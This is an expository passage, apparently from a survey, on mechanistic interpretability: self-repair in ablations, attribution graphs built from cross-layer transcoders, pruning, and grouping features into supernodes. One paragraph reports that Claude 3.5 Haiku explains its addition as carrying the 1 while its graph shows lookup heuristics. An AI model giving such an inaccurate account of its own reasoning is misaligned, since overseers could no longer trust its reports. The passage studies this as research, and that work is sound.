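Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Chinchilla 7B shows self-repair despite being trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues offer a related conjecture, that training itself occasionally breaks components and so rewards robustness. Dropout may have the opposite effect on corrections between adjacent layers. Patrawala and colleagues found no such corrections in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and they suggest that the dropout in these architectures may be the reason.

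Cancellation has more direct support. It accounts for the two suppressing heads in GPT-2 small, the neurons Rushing and Nanda found, and most of the repair in the smallest Pythia model. On this account, repair is a side effect of a mechanism that is useful in ordinary runs. Gupta and colleagues propose that suppression may correct an overshoot, because in the four smaller Pythia models the right name's lead peaks before the last layer and then falls. The two largest models show no overshoot and have little suppression. The pattern across training also fits this explanation, but nobody has intervened during training to test it.

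Normalization causes some repair. Ahmad and colleagues put its share at no more than 4.5% in the cases they audited, while Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is 30%. Rushing and Nanda replaced a head's output with something unrelated, which tends to shorten the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues moved a neuron towards its value on a matching statement, which need not shorten it. Normalization also can't explain most of the backups' growth in importance in GPT-2 small. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* kept the normalization fixed, the documented backups retained about 80% of that growth.

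Rushing and Nanda also discuss a broader hypothesis, iterative inference, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer reduces its error. If one head fails to copy the name, the signal that a name is needed remains in the stream, and a later head that can copy the name does so. When they gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, the backups began copying names, which supports the hypothesis. They also saw these heads copying names in ordinary text, so "backup" describes their role in one task. But models do not seem to compensate for the loss of heads that continue repeated text, and the hypothesis does little to explain circuits in which heads depend on one another in a fixed order.

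### What an explanation should report

An explanation that allows for redundancy has to include the effects of removing components together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures a component's effect in the intact model and again after removing a chosen main set, then ranks components by how much the effect grows. In the two-component example, B's effect grows from 0 to 1. The paper proves that scoring each component separately in the intact model cannot always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. In GPT-2 small, this ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The method is much less reliable where nobody has already identified the backups. In twelve tests on several mechanisms, its ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

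A group of components can matter even when no single member appears to matter. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for groups of attention heads whose joint removal produces a chosen type of impaired language. Removing just one head did not produce the impairment in any of the 50 groups that had two or more heads. On a 15-item test, the damaged models got a median of 4 items right, which rose to 5.5 after restoring the best single head and to 8 after restoring all the removed heads.

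An explanation should also state when a backup acts. In GPT-2 small, the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the documented backups did not stand out. The strength of the response depends on how much of the signal is removed, which the usual ablations do not control. Ahmad and colleagues show that setting a neuron to zero, or to its average, removes a different share of the signal on each prompt. A report of self-repair therefore needs to give the replacement value, the prompts and whether normalization could change. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization fixed.

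Single ablations remain useful for finding the main parts of a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair rarely hides them, though it can put borderline components on the wrong side of a cutoff. Conclusions about necessity are harder to justify. A head whose removal changes nothing may still supply much of the answer in ordinary runs. Such heads are still worth describing. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents an arithmetic circuit from Llama-3-8B, and one agent also explained the components whose removal has no effect.

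A large direct effect also does not make a head necessary. GPT-2 small chooses the right name nearly as well without its name movers. These heads supply much of the right name's lead in the intact model, but when they are removed, eight other heads supply more of it than before. Whether any of those eight is necessary depends on which other heads are missing.

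## Attribution graphs and what pruning leaves out

Expanding a transformer into paths gives too many terms, and the paths run through heads and neurons that often do several unrelated things. In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), which introduced a method that traces paths between sparse features instead. The method replaces a model's MLPs with features, draws a graph of how the features active on one prompt affect one another, and then discards most of the graph. The team applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024.

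### Replacing the MLPs

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP, while a cross-layer transcoder covers all the layers at once. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If *x*ₗ is the stream at layer *l* and *ŷ*ₗ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP, then

*a*ₗ = JumpReLU(*E*ₗ *x*ₗ)

*ŷ*ₗ = Σₖ≤ₗ *D*ₖ→ₗ *a*ₖ

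Here *a*ₗ lists the activations of the features that read at layer *l*, and the matrices *E* and *D* determine what the features read and write. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Training minimizes the squared prediction error over all layers plus a penalty on active features.

Features that write to many layers shorten the graph. Models often amplify the same signal in one layer after another, and with a separate transcoder for each layer, every repetition adds a step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced that path with features in layer 1, and the average path from the prompt to the answer fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

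The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on each token, and its normalized reconstruction error is about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. Replacing all the MLPs with the features gives a replacement model. The 18-layer model and its replacement had the same most likely next token on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completes correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

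The replacement does worse than the error at each layer suggests, because each layer works from the imperfect output of the layers before it. *DifFRACT* (2026) shows such losses by replacing the MLPs of an image generator with transcoders. The new images kept the composition, object placement and style, but lost textures, small objects and sharp edges.

### The graph for one prompt

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model until it reproduces the original run exactly. They fix the attention patterns and normalization factors at their values from that run. At each layer and token position, they also add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the predicted one. The only nonlinearity left in this model, which they call the local replacement model, is the features' thresholds. It has the same logits as the original by construction, so its accuracy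 on that prompt is no evidence that it works in the same way.

An attribution graph describes this corrected model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the most likely next tokens, and error nodes, which hold the corrections. The edge from feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*ₛ · Σₗ *d*ₛ,ₗ · *J*ₗ · *e*ₜ

where *a*ₛ is the activation of *s*, *d*ₛ,ₗ is the vector it writes at layer *l*, and *e*ₜ is the direction that *t* reads. The matrix *J*ₗ carries the stream from layer *l* to *t* and is a sum over every path through the frozen attention heads and the skip connections. Each edge therefore contains a small path expansion of its own.

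The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input. If a "Texas" feature receives 3 from a "Dallas" feature, 1.5 from a "state" feature and −0.5 from an error node, its input is 4, and it is active if its threshold is below 4. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, that one backward pass through the model gives all the edges into a feature.

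### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the influence of one node on another is the total strength of all paths between them. With the rescaled edges in a matrix *A*, the influences are

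*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths of two steps, and so on. The series ends because no path in the graph loops back.

Suppose a logit gets 0.6 of its input from feature P and 0.4 from feature Q. Q gets half of its input from P and half from an error node, and P gets all of its input from a token. P's influence on the logit is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, Q's is 0.4, and the error node's is 0.2.

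Two scores measure how much of a graph the features explain. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts from tokens rather than error nodes, which is 0.8 in this example. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error node, with more weight on influential nodes. The logit and P score 1 and Q scores 0.5, so completeness is (1 + 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5) / 2.2 = 0.91. Completeness is the more lenient score because it gives partial credit to a path that starts in an error node but runs through known features. On a phrase from a patent document that ends in "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37.

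Pruning keeps the most influential nodes until they account for a chosen share of the total influence (80% by default), then does the same for edges (98% by default). Deleted nodes then count as errors. If we delete Q from the example, completeness falls to 0.75 and the replacement score to 0.6. In real graphs, the default settings keep about one node in ten and one edge in 500, and completeness falls by about 20%.

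Ameisen and colleagues report how pruning affects completeness for a prompt that the model completes with an acronym. The last column shows the gain in completeness per node added since the row above.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness | Gain per added node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.021 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 | 0.0043 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.0016 |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | 0.0004 |

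The explanation of one token on one prompt has a long tail, with the first 27 nodes contributing on average about fifty times as much as the last 99. The returns diminish steadily, so there is no natural cutoff, and the researchers call their thresholds arbitrary. Keeping more features would not remove the original error nodes, which account for part of the missing 0.13 in the largest graph. The scores are also unsigned, so some nodes in the tail may push against the answer.

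To make the smaller diagrams that people read, researchers pick out the nodes they find most interesting and group them by hand into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams often omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that recognize a maths problem. The completeness of 0.70 therefore applies to the 55-node graph, not to simplified diagrams of it.

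In a 2025 report by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared two ways to get a small graph, pruning it or training the transcoder to use fewer features. Neither worked best alone, so they recommend training a transcoder with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

### 36 + 59

Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. To label the features active at the equals sign, Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, much as Nikankin and colleagues had done for neurons. Within this range, the plot shows exactly when a feature is active. Labels based on ordinary text were less reliable. The researchers had at first thought that one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it detects the addition of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9.

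The graph shows parallel paths. On one, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a lookup feature that is active when both hold, which feeds a feature for sums that end in 5. On another, features for the rough size of the two numbers feed a lookup feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. A third path estimates the size more precisely. The paths meet in the last layers, where they combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

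The lookup features are there because no feature can detect a general sum in one step. A feature that receives separate information about two numbers has an input of the form *f*(*x*, *y*) = *g*(*x*) + *h*(*y*) + *c*. It follows that

*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4)

since both sides contain the same four terms. A detector for "the sum is 5" must be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both terms on the left exceed its threshold. At least one term on the right must then exceed it too, and the detector also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The same limit applies to the network's own neurons. A feature for "6 and 9" avoids the problem because it only needs both numbers to have the right last digit. Lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and other pairs can then all feed one feature for sums that end in 5.

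Ameisen and colleagues write that the "Bag of Heuristics" becomes a "Graph of Heuristics". Many of the features behave like the heuristics in Llama3-8B. For example, the 6 + 9 feature directly raises the logits of numbers that end in 5. But it also feeds later features, and almost no feature represents the full answer until the very last layers. A list of the heuristics would leave out the connections that turn two last digits into a property of the sum.

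Interventions broadly confirmed these connections. Setting the "ends in 6" features to the negative of their normal activation suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the "near 92" features mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept its estimate of the sum's size. But doing the same to the "ends in 9" features produced 91, although 6 + 6 would end in 2, so the researchers warn against reading much into such results.

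The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), found that the 6 + 9 feature was also active outside arithmetic prompts, on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Haiku predicted 1995 as the citation's year. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. When asked how it had got 95 from 36 + 59, Haiku described adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the graph for the answer 95 contained the same lookup and size features.

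The lookup features could partly be a product of the transcoder. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition in other models as rotation on a helix, and Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" such geometry. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not the arrangement of the numbers, so a smooth curve may be split into many separate features.

For one model, there is evidence that transcoder features match real neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, searched three open transcoders for the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the features that write the sum were close copies of those neurons, and only these copies had strong effects. Ablating their contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

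### Testing graphs against the network

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so conclusions drawn from it about the original network are hypotheses. Ameisen and colleagues tested these hypotheses on 20 prompts by ablating every feature from each graph in the original network and measuring how much later features changed. The rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating it was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the feature pairs identically. Influence also predicted the effect of ablation on the model's output better than direct edges or activation strength did.

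Part of this agreement is automatic. The procedure freezes attention and holds MLP outputs fixed within a range of layers, so direct effects inside that range have to match the graph. If the graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, inhibiting A will lower B almost regardless of whether the graph is right. The informative test is whether C falls too.

A stricter test makes the same change in the local replacement model and in the real one, then compares the effects at each later layer. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded in the layers after that. The direction got worse gradually, but the size of the response could be badly wrong, and larger dictionaries did no better. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization is the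 cause, since the real network rescales its residual stream after a change and the local replacement model does not.

The interventions in the case studies look more successful than you would expect from these numbers, partly because they are less demanding tests. Researchers usually change a whole group of features, check only the direction of the effect, and report the range of layers where the effect is largest. They also make large changes to the features' activations. Hanna and colleagues repeated one of the companion paper's experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original activation on a matching prompt about Oakland. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.44 to 0.09, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at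 0.30. This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, but much weaker evidence about how much those features contribute at their normal strength.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs give satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even for those prompts the highlighted mechanisms cover a small fraction of what the model does.

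### Steps that the transcoder skips

A transcoder can also match a network's activity while computing it differently. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a one-layer network that takes the absolute value of each input number. When 5% of the training examples were copies of a single point, the transcoder learned a feature for just that point, although the network processes it like any other. The point has three non-zero entries, and sparsity pressure favors one feature that memorizes the point over three that each handle one entry.

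Olah's remedy was to penalize differences between the network's Jacobian and the transcoder's. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output responds to a small change in each input. The penalty removed the memorizing feature but left some other features slightly distorted. Olah doubts that a perfect match is desirable in real models, because superposition blurs the Jacobian.

Cross-layer transcoders can also turn a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows this in a toy network with a known circuit. The first of the network's two MLP layers compares *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, and the second checks whether both pairs differ. Under enough sparsity pressure, the transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer features, because its first-layer features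 wrote the final answer directly.

The usual sparsity penalty favors one feature that writes to many layers over a separate feature at each layer, because it depends on the combined length of all the vectors a feature writes. Writing equally strongly to 16 layers makes that length four times as great as writing to one, whereas using 16 separate features would make the penalty about 16 times as great. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge in their Copenhagen example that a cross-layer graph can hide real steps. The separate transcoders had shown Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other across layers, but the cross-layer graph hides this. Some of the steps removed in the drop from 3.7 to 2.3 may therefore be ones the network really takes.

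Evidence from real language models is preliminary. When Gemma-2-2B recites a widely copied software licence, the graph from separate transcoders includes general features for lists of verbs, while the graph from a cross-layer transcoder looks like pure memorization. Nobody knows the model's true circuit, so either graph could be misleading.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also raise a doubt about separate transcoders. In 13 open ones, features that closely copy a single neuron account for roughly half of all feature activity in the late layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The neuron copies alone also reached about 0.3, while the remaining features reached only about 0.05 and tended to change when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. In two small cross-layer transcoders, the features that relied most on writing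 to later layers resembled neurons least, though the researchers call this result preliminary. Raw neurons can also serve as the nodes of an attribution graph.

### Errors, attention and silent features

Error nodes are the most visible gap in an attribution graph, because an input from one can't be traced further back. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written in scrambled capitals, for password-stealing software, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not find out what had activated the refusal features.

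Making a replacement model imitate the original more closely does not necessarily raise its replacement score. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues trained GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. Training from scratch has become much easier, at least for small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Training for the Llama model took 17 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors.

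Attribution graphs also omit how attention patterns are computed, because they treat those patterns as fixed. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" features on the earlier token raise the logit of "Sally", but not why the model attended to that token. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model chose that option.

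Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. A head's attention score is a product of two vectors, one from the position that is looking and one from the position it looks at. If each is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every pair:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢ *b*ⱼ (*v*ᵢ · *W* · *v*ⱼ)

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are the activations of features at the two positions, *v*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are their directions, and *W* is a matrix specific to the head. The remaining terms account for biases and errors. A hundred active features at each position give 10,000 pairs, so researchers list only the largest.

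In the Sally example, the important heads combined a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues stopped 3% to 10% of the heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature, the model suggested generic aunt names instead of "Sally". When they froze the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that the other heads had been compensating. For the multiple-choice question, the heads looked for features that mark an answer as correct.

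The extension uses sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders at every layer, so effects through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the given prompt. It also explains each attention score separately, although a head's attention depends on how the scores at all positions compare.

Inactive features can matter as much as active ones. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features are off, but a standard graph contains only active features. Lindsey and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin". This requires guessing the right comparison, so it gives up some of the main advantage of attribution graphs, which is that they need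 no hypothesis in advance.

### Weights that hold across prompts

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces". One graph shows how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. This is a serious limit when a model uses a bag of heuristics. Researchers at the company Goodfire traced how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. One feature was active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11. Others promoted large numbers whatever the first year was, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task. A graph for a prompt with 1784 as the first year would presumably contain a different set of features.

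Cross-layer transcoders do offer weights that are the same for every prompt. The direct connection from feature *s* to feature *t* through the residual stream, without attention, is

*V*(*s*, *t*) = (Σₗ *d*ₛ,ₗ) · *e*ₜ

where the sum covers the layers between them. As in the one-layer model that completes "ACETYLCHOLIN", however, some large weights are only interference between features that share the stream. Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of 1,000 features from the 18-layer model over about 150 million tokens. Even among the very largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active at the same time.

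One remedy multiplies each weight by a measure of how strongly *s* is active when *t* is:

*V*(*s*, *t*) · E[*a*ₛ*a*ₜ] / E[*a*ₜ]

where E is the average over a large body of text. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this ranking filtered out many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee. But many extremely small weights also rose to the top because the features at either end are often active together. The ranking also misses suppression, since a feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active alongside it. And neither version of the weights includes connections through attention.

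The other remedy is to restrict the domain. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on at least ten of the 10,000 addition prompts, most of the connections between those features made sense. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features are prominent on two-digit addition. The resulting map covers one narrow skill, and its lookup features feed its sum features much as they do in the graph for 36 + 59. For skills without such a well-defined set of prompts, Hanna and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to combine the graphs of many prompts into one mechanism.

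## Grouping features into supernodes, families and hierarchies

One obstacle to combining the graphs of many prompts is that different features often do the same job on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be. Features also tended to become more specific as the researchers enlarged the transcoder. A feature that is active on only some of the prompts may still represent something sensible, such as one kind of context that calls for the word. But anyone who wants to know how Haiku comes to write "during" has to group these features together.

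### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces a smaller dictionary's single cat feature with one for each breed. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it as a case where the sets of inputs that activate the narrow features hardly overlap and together cover the set that activates the broad feature. Every cat still activates some feature in the larger dictionary, but no single feature represents cats in general.

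Feature absorption makes a broad feature stay off in some cases it should cover. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for U.S. cities and another for New York. Text about New York should activate both, but training penalizes every active feature. If the New York feature writes the "U.S. city" direction as well as what is specific to New York, the general feature is not needed for New York. It then stays off there, and perhaps for Los Angeles too, and comes to mean "U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles". A researcher who reads its top examples would label it "U.S. cities", and might wrongly conclude from its inactivity on New York text that the model had not recognized New York as a U.S. city.

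The same penalty can also merge a family of concepts into one feature. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this happens. (They call it absorption too, though it differs from the New York case.) Suppose apple, banana and pear share a "fruit" direction, and each also has a part of its own with length α. If *k* of them are present and each active feature costs λ, giving every fruit its own feature costs *k*λ and leaves no error. Using only the shared feature costs λ, plus an error of α² for each missing part. The shared feature is cheaper when

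λ > α² · *k* / (*k* − 1)

With three fruits and α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.375. So whether a dictionary contains "fruit" or the three individual fruits depends on both the network and the penalty the researcher chose.

Splitting may be partly a problem of middle-sized dictionaries. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that if a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, larger dictionaries should recover more of them, starting with the most common. Parents that disappear through splitting should return in still larger dictionaries, alongside their children. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger size. For word prefixes, places and species, recovery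 at every level of the hierarchy was best in one of the two largest sizes, and some parents did vanish and come back. The theory requires a suitable sparsity setting, and nobody has shown that the "during" features would behave this way, even though Haiku's transcoder already had 30 million features.

### Grouping by hand

The usual remedy is to group related features into supernodes. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer research model completes with "DAG", three features are active on "Digital". Each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one unit.

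They group features that are active in similar contexts, raise the same tokens, or have similar edges in the graph, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to affect later nodes with the same sign. A group can include features that mostly represent something else, as their "Michael Jordan" supernode does with a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

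Grouping therefore depends on the prompt. If a prompt depended on the difference between digital cameras and digital clocks, the three "Digital" features might need separate supernodes. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Louisiana and Oklahoma can share a supernode for neighbouring states, but a question about Tulsa would need a separate supernode for Oklahoma.

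Once the groups exist, the edges between them need a rule. Ameisen and colleagues average the edges into a group's members, giving more weight to members that get more of their input from outside the group:

edge(*S* → *T*) = Σₜ *e*ₜ · (Σₛ *A*ₛₜ) / Σₜ *e*ₜ

*A*ₛₜ is the share of feature *t*'s input that comes from feature *s*, and *e*ₜ is the share that comes from outside *T*. Suppose *T* has two members. One gets 80% of its input from outside *T*, including 60% from *S*, and the other gets 20% from outside, including 10% from *S*. The edge from *S* to *T* is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5, whereas a plain average would give 0.35. The weighting keeps a feature that gets most of its input from other members of *T* from diluting the edge.

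Group size also affects the results of interventions. In the acronym example, the "say D" supernode has six features and the "say A" supernode has one. Reversing the activation of "say A" barely changed the answer, and the researchers had to push it to −5 times its normal value to see an effect. A weak response can therefore mean that the group has few features, or that it acts only through other groups, as "say A" does.

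Grouping features by hand probably loses information, and it makes mechanisms hard to compare across prompts because different features from the same category may be active on each prompt. It is also slow. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that a researcher needs one to two hours to fully annotate one graph. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically by the vectors the features write or by their edges, but found that no automated method could produce all the groupings they needed.

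### Clustering by causes and effects

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process, from the graph to the labels. Its nodes are the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though the method would work for other features. It describes each neuron on each prompt with two lists of numbers. The input profile gives the share of the neuron's activation that comes from each token in the prompt, and the output profile gives the neuron's contribution to each of the five highest logits. Each number in these profiles is a value multiplied by a gradient, like the edge weights in the graph.

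The more common evidence is the text around the token where a neuron is most active and the tokens its output vector directly promotes. Arora and colleagues show that this leaves out a lot. The eight preceding tokens accounted for most of a typical neuron's activation only in the first three layers. More than half the time, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token, so it acted through later components.

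To compare two neurons, they calculate the cosine similarity of the input profiles and of the output profiles, set negative values to zero, and take the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2 · *in* · *out* / (*in* + *out*)

They then average this over the prompts on which both neurons appear. Suppose two neurons respond to the same words (input similarity 0.9) but push the answer in opposite directions (output similarity −0.8). A plain average gives 0.05 and the harmonic mean gives 0. If the output similarity is 0.1, the plain average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is only 0.18. Two neurons therefore count as similar only if both their input and output similarities are high.

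The last step, spectral clustering, treats the similarities as the strengths of links between neurons, places strongly linked neurons close together in a new space, and divides that space into a number of clusters that the researchers choose by hand. The table shows results for 64 clusters on questions about state capitals. Unevenness in size is the spread of cluster sizes divided by their average. Cohesion runs from −1 to 1, and at 0 a neuron is about as close to another cluster as to its own. The last column counts pairs of neurons in the same cluster whose contributions have opposite signs on every logit.

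| Method | Unevenness of sizes | Cohesion | Opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, spectral | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Plain mean (negatives set to 0), spectral | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, spectral without normalization | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| K-means on the joined profiles | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Ward clustering on the joined profiles | 5.18 | −0.05 | 12.4% |

The harmonic mean kept opposed neurons apart and avoided one giant cluster. But a cohesion of 0.19 is low. The neurons' roles have no sharp boundaries, and other groupings would have been nearly as good.

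To label a cluster, one language model writes a description of the cluster's averaged profile. A second model predicts the profile from only the description and the prompts, and the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real profiles. Arora and colleagues compared these labels with an expert's on eight supernodes that people had assembled for the Dallas question. For inputs, the expert's labels averaged 0.779 and the machine's 0.774. For outputs, the expert's averaged 0.648 and the machine's 0.812. The machine had an advantage because the researchers kept the best of 20 descriptions by the same score. Its labels did worse where the group was subtle, scoring 0.437 on the inputs of the "say Austin" group against the expert's 0.665.

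Setting clusters to zero gave mostly sensible results. Llama normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Removing the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised the probability of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Removing the cluster that promotes the first word of a capital city made the model answer "Texas". But most clusters had little effect on their own.

A harder test used a prompt in which an impatient user with leftover pills complains of "ridiculous" advice, and Llama sometimes recommends taking all the pills at once. The unmodified model gave harmful advice in 28% of replies. Removing a 13-neuron cluster labelled "pills safety redirect", which responds to the word "pills", raised this to 88%, as its label suggests. Doubling a cluster that responds to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. But removing a cluster labelled "medication safety deflection" reduced harmful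 replies to zero, and doubling it raised them to 38%, the opposite of what its label suggests. A label can therefore describe a cluster's profiles and still lead to a wrong prediction about the effect of removing or doubling the cluster.

### Probe prompts and language-model annotators

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses fixed rules to give each feature a role and a name, and groups features that share both into a supernode. A language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, and the researchers record how each feature responds to them. On "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature of Gemma-2-2B's cross-layer transcoder is most active on "is". On the new prompts it is most active on "is", "the" or "as", always just before the word "capital", so the rules label it "say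 capital". Other roles cover features that respond to one content word, to a family of related words, or diffusely to a whole relation.

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the supernodes for one answer and amplified the matching supernodes from another prompt's graph. If the groups are right, the model should answer a question about Fort Wayne, Indiana, with the capital of Minnesota. The table shows how often the model's continuation contained the intended answer.

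| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The figures for the labelled groups are generous, because a pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of supernodes worked at any strength tried. Using the city, state and capital supernodes together at the default strength gave a success rate of 31.5% on the first task. Leaving out the city raised it to 43.6%. The gap between the columns is still large, even though the controls also had a search over strengths.

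The Dallas graph also had a human grouping of 22 features. With Dallas as the target and 49 other states as sources, interventions succeeded for 40 states using the automatic groups and for 38 using the human groups. With the labels on the same 22 features shuffled, the interventions failed for every state. The human groups needed about 4 features per intervention, compared with 97 for the automatic groups, which suggests that many members of the automatic groups contribute little.

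Birardi and Paulo tested one model on English questions that need two steps of recall. They had to add French function words to the rules to get coherent groups on a French prompt. The graphs hold attention fixed while the swaps let it change, which may explain some failures. They tuned the rules' thresholds on a few pilot graphs, though moving any threshold by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features. The four roles are coarser than the types found by unsupervised clustering of the same measurements, which favoured eight to thirteen.

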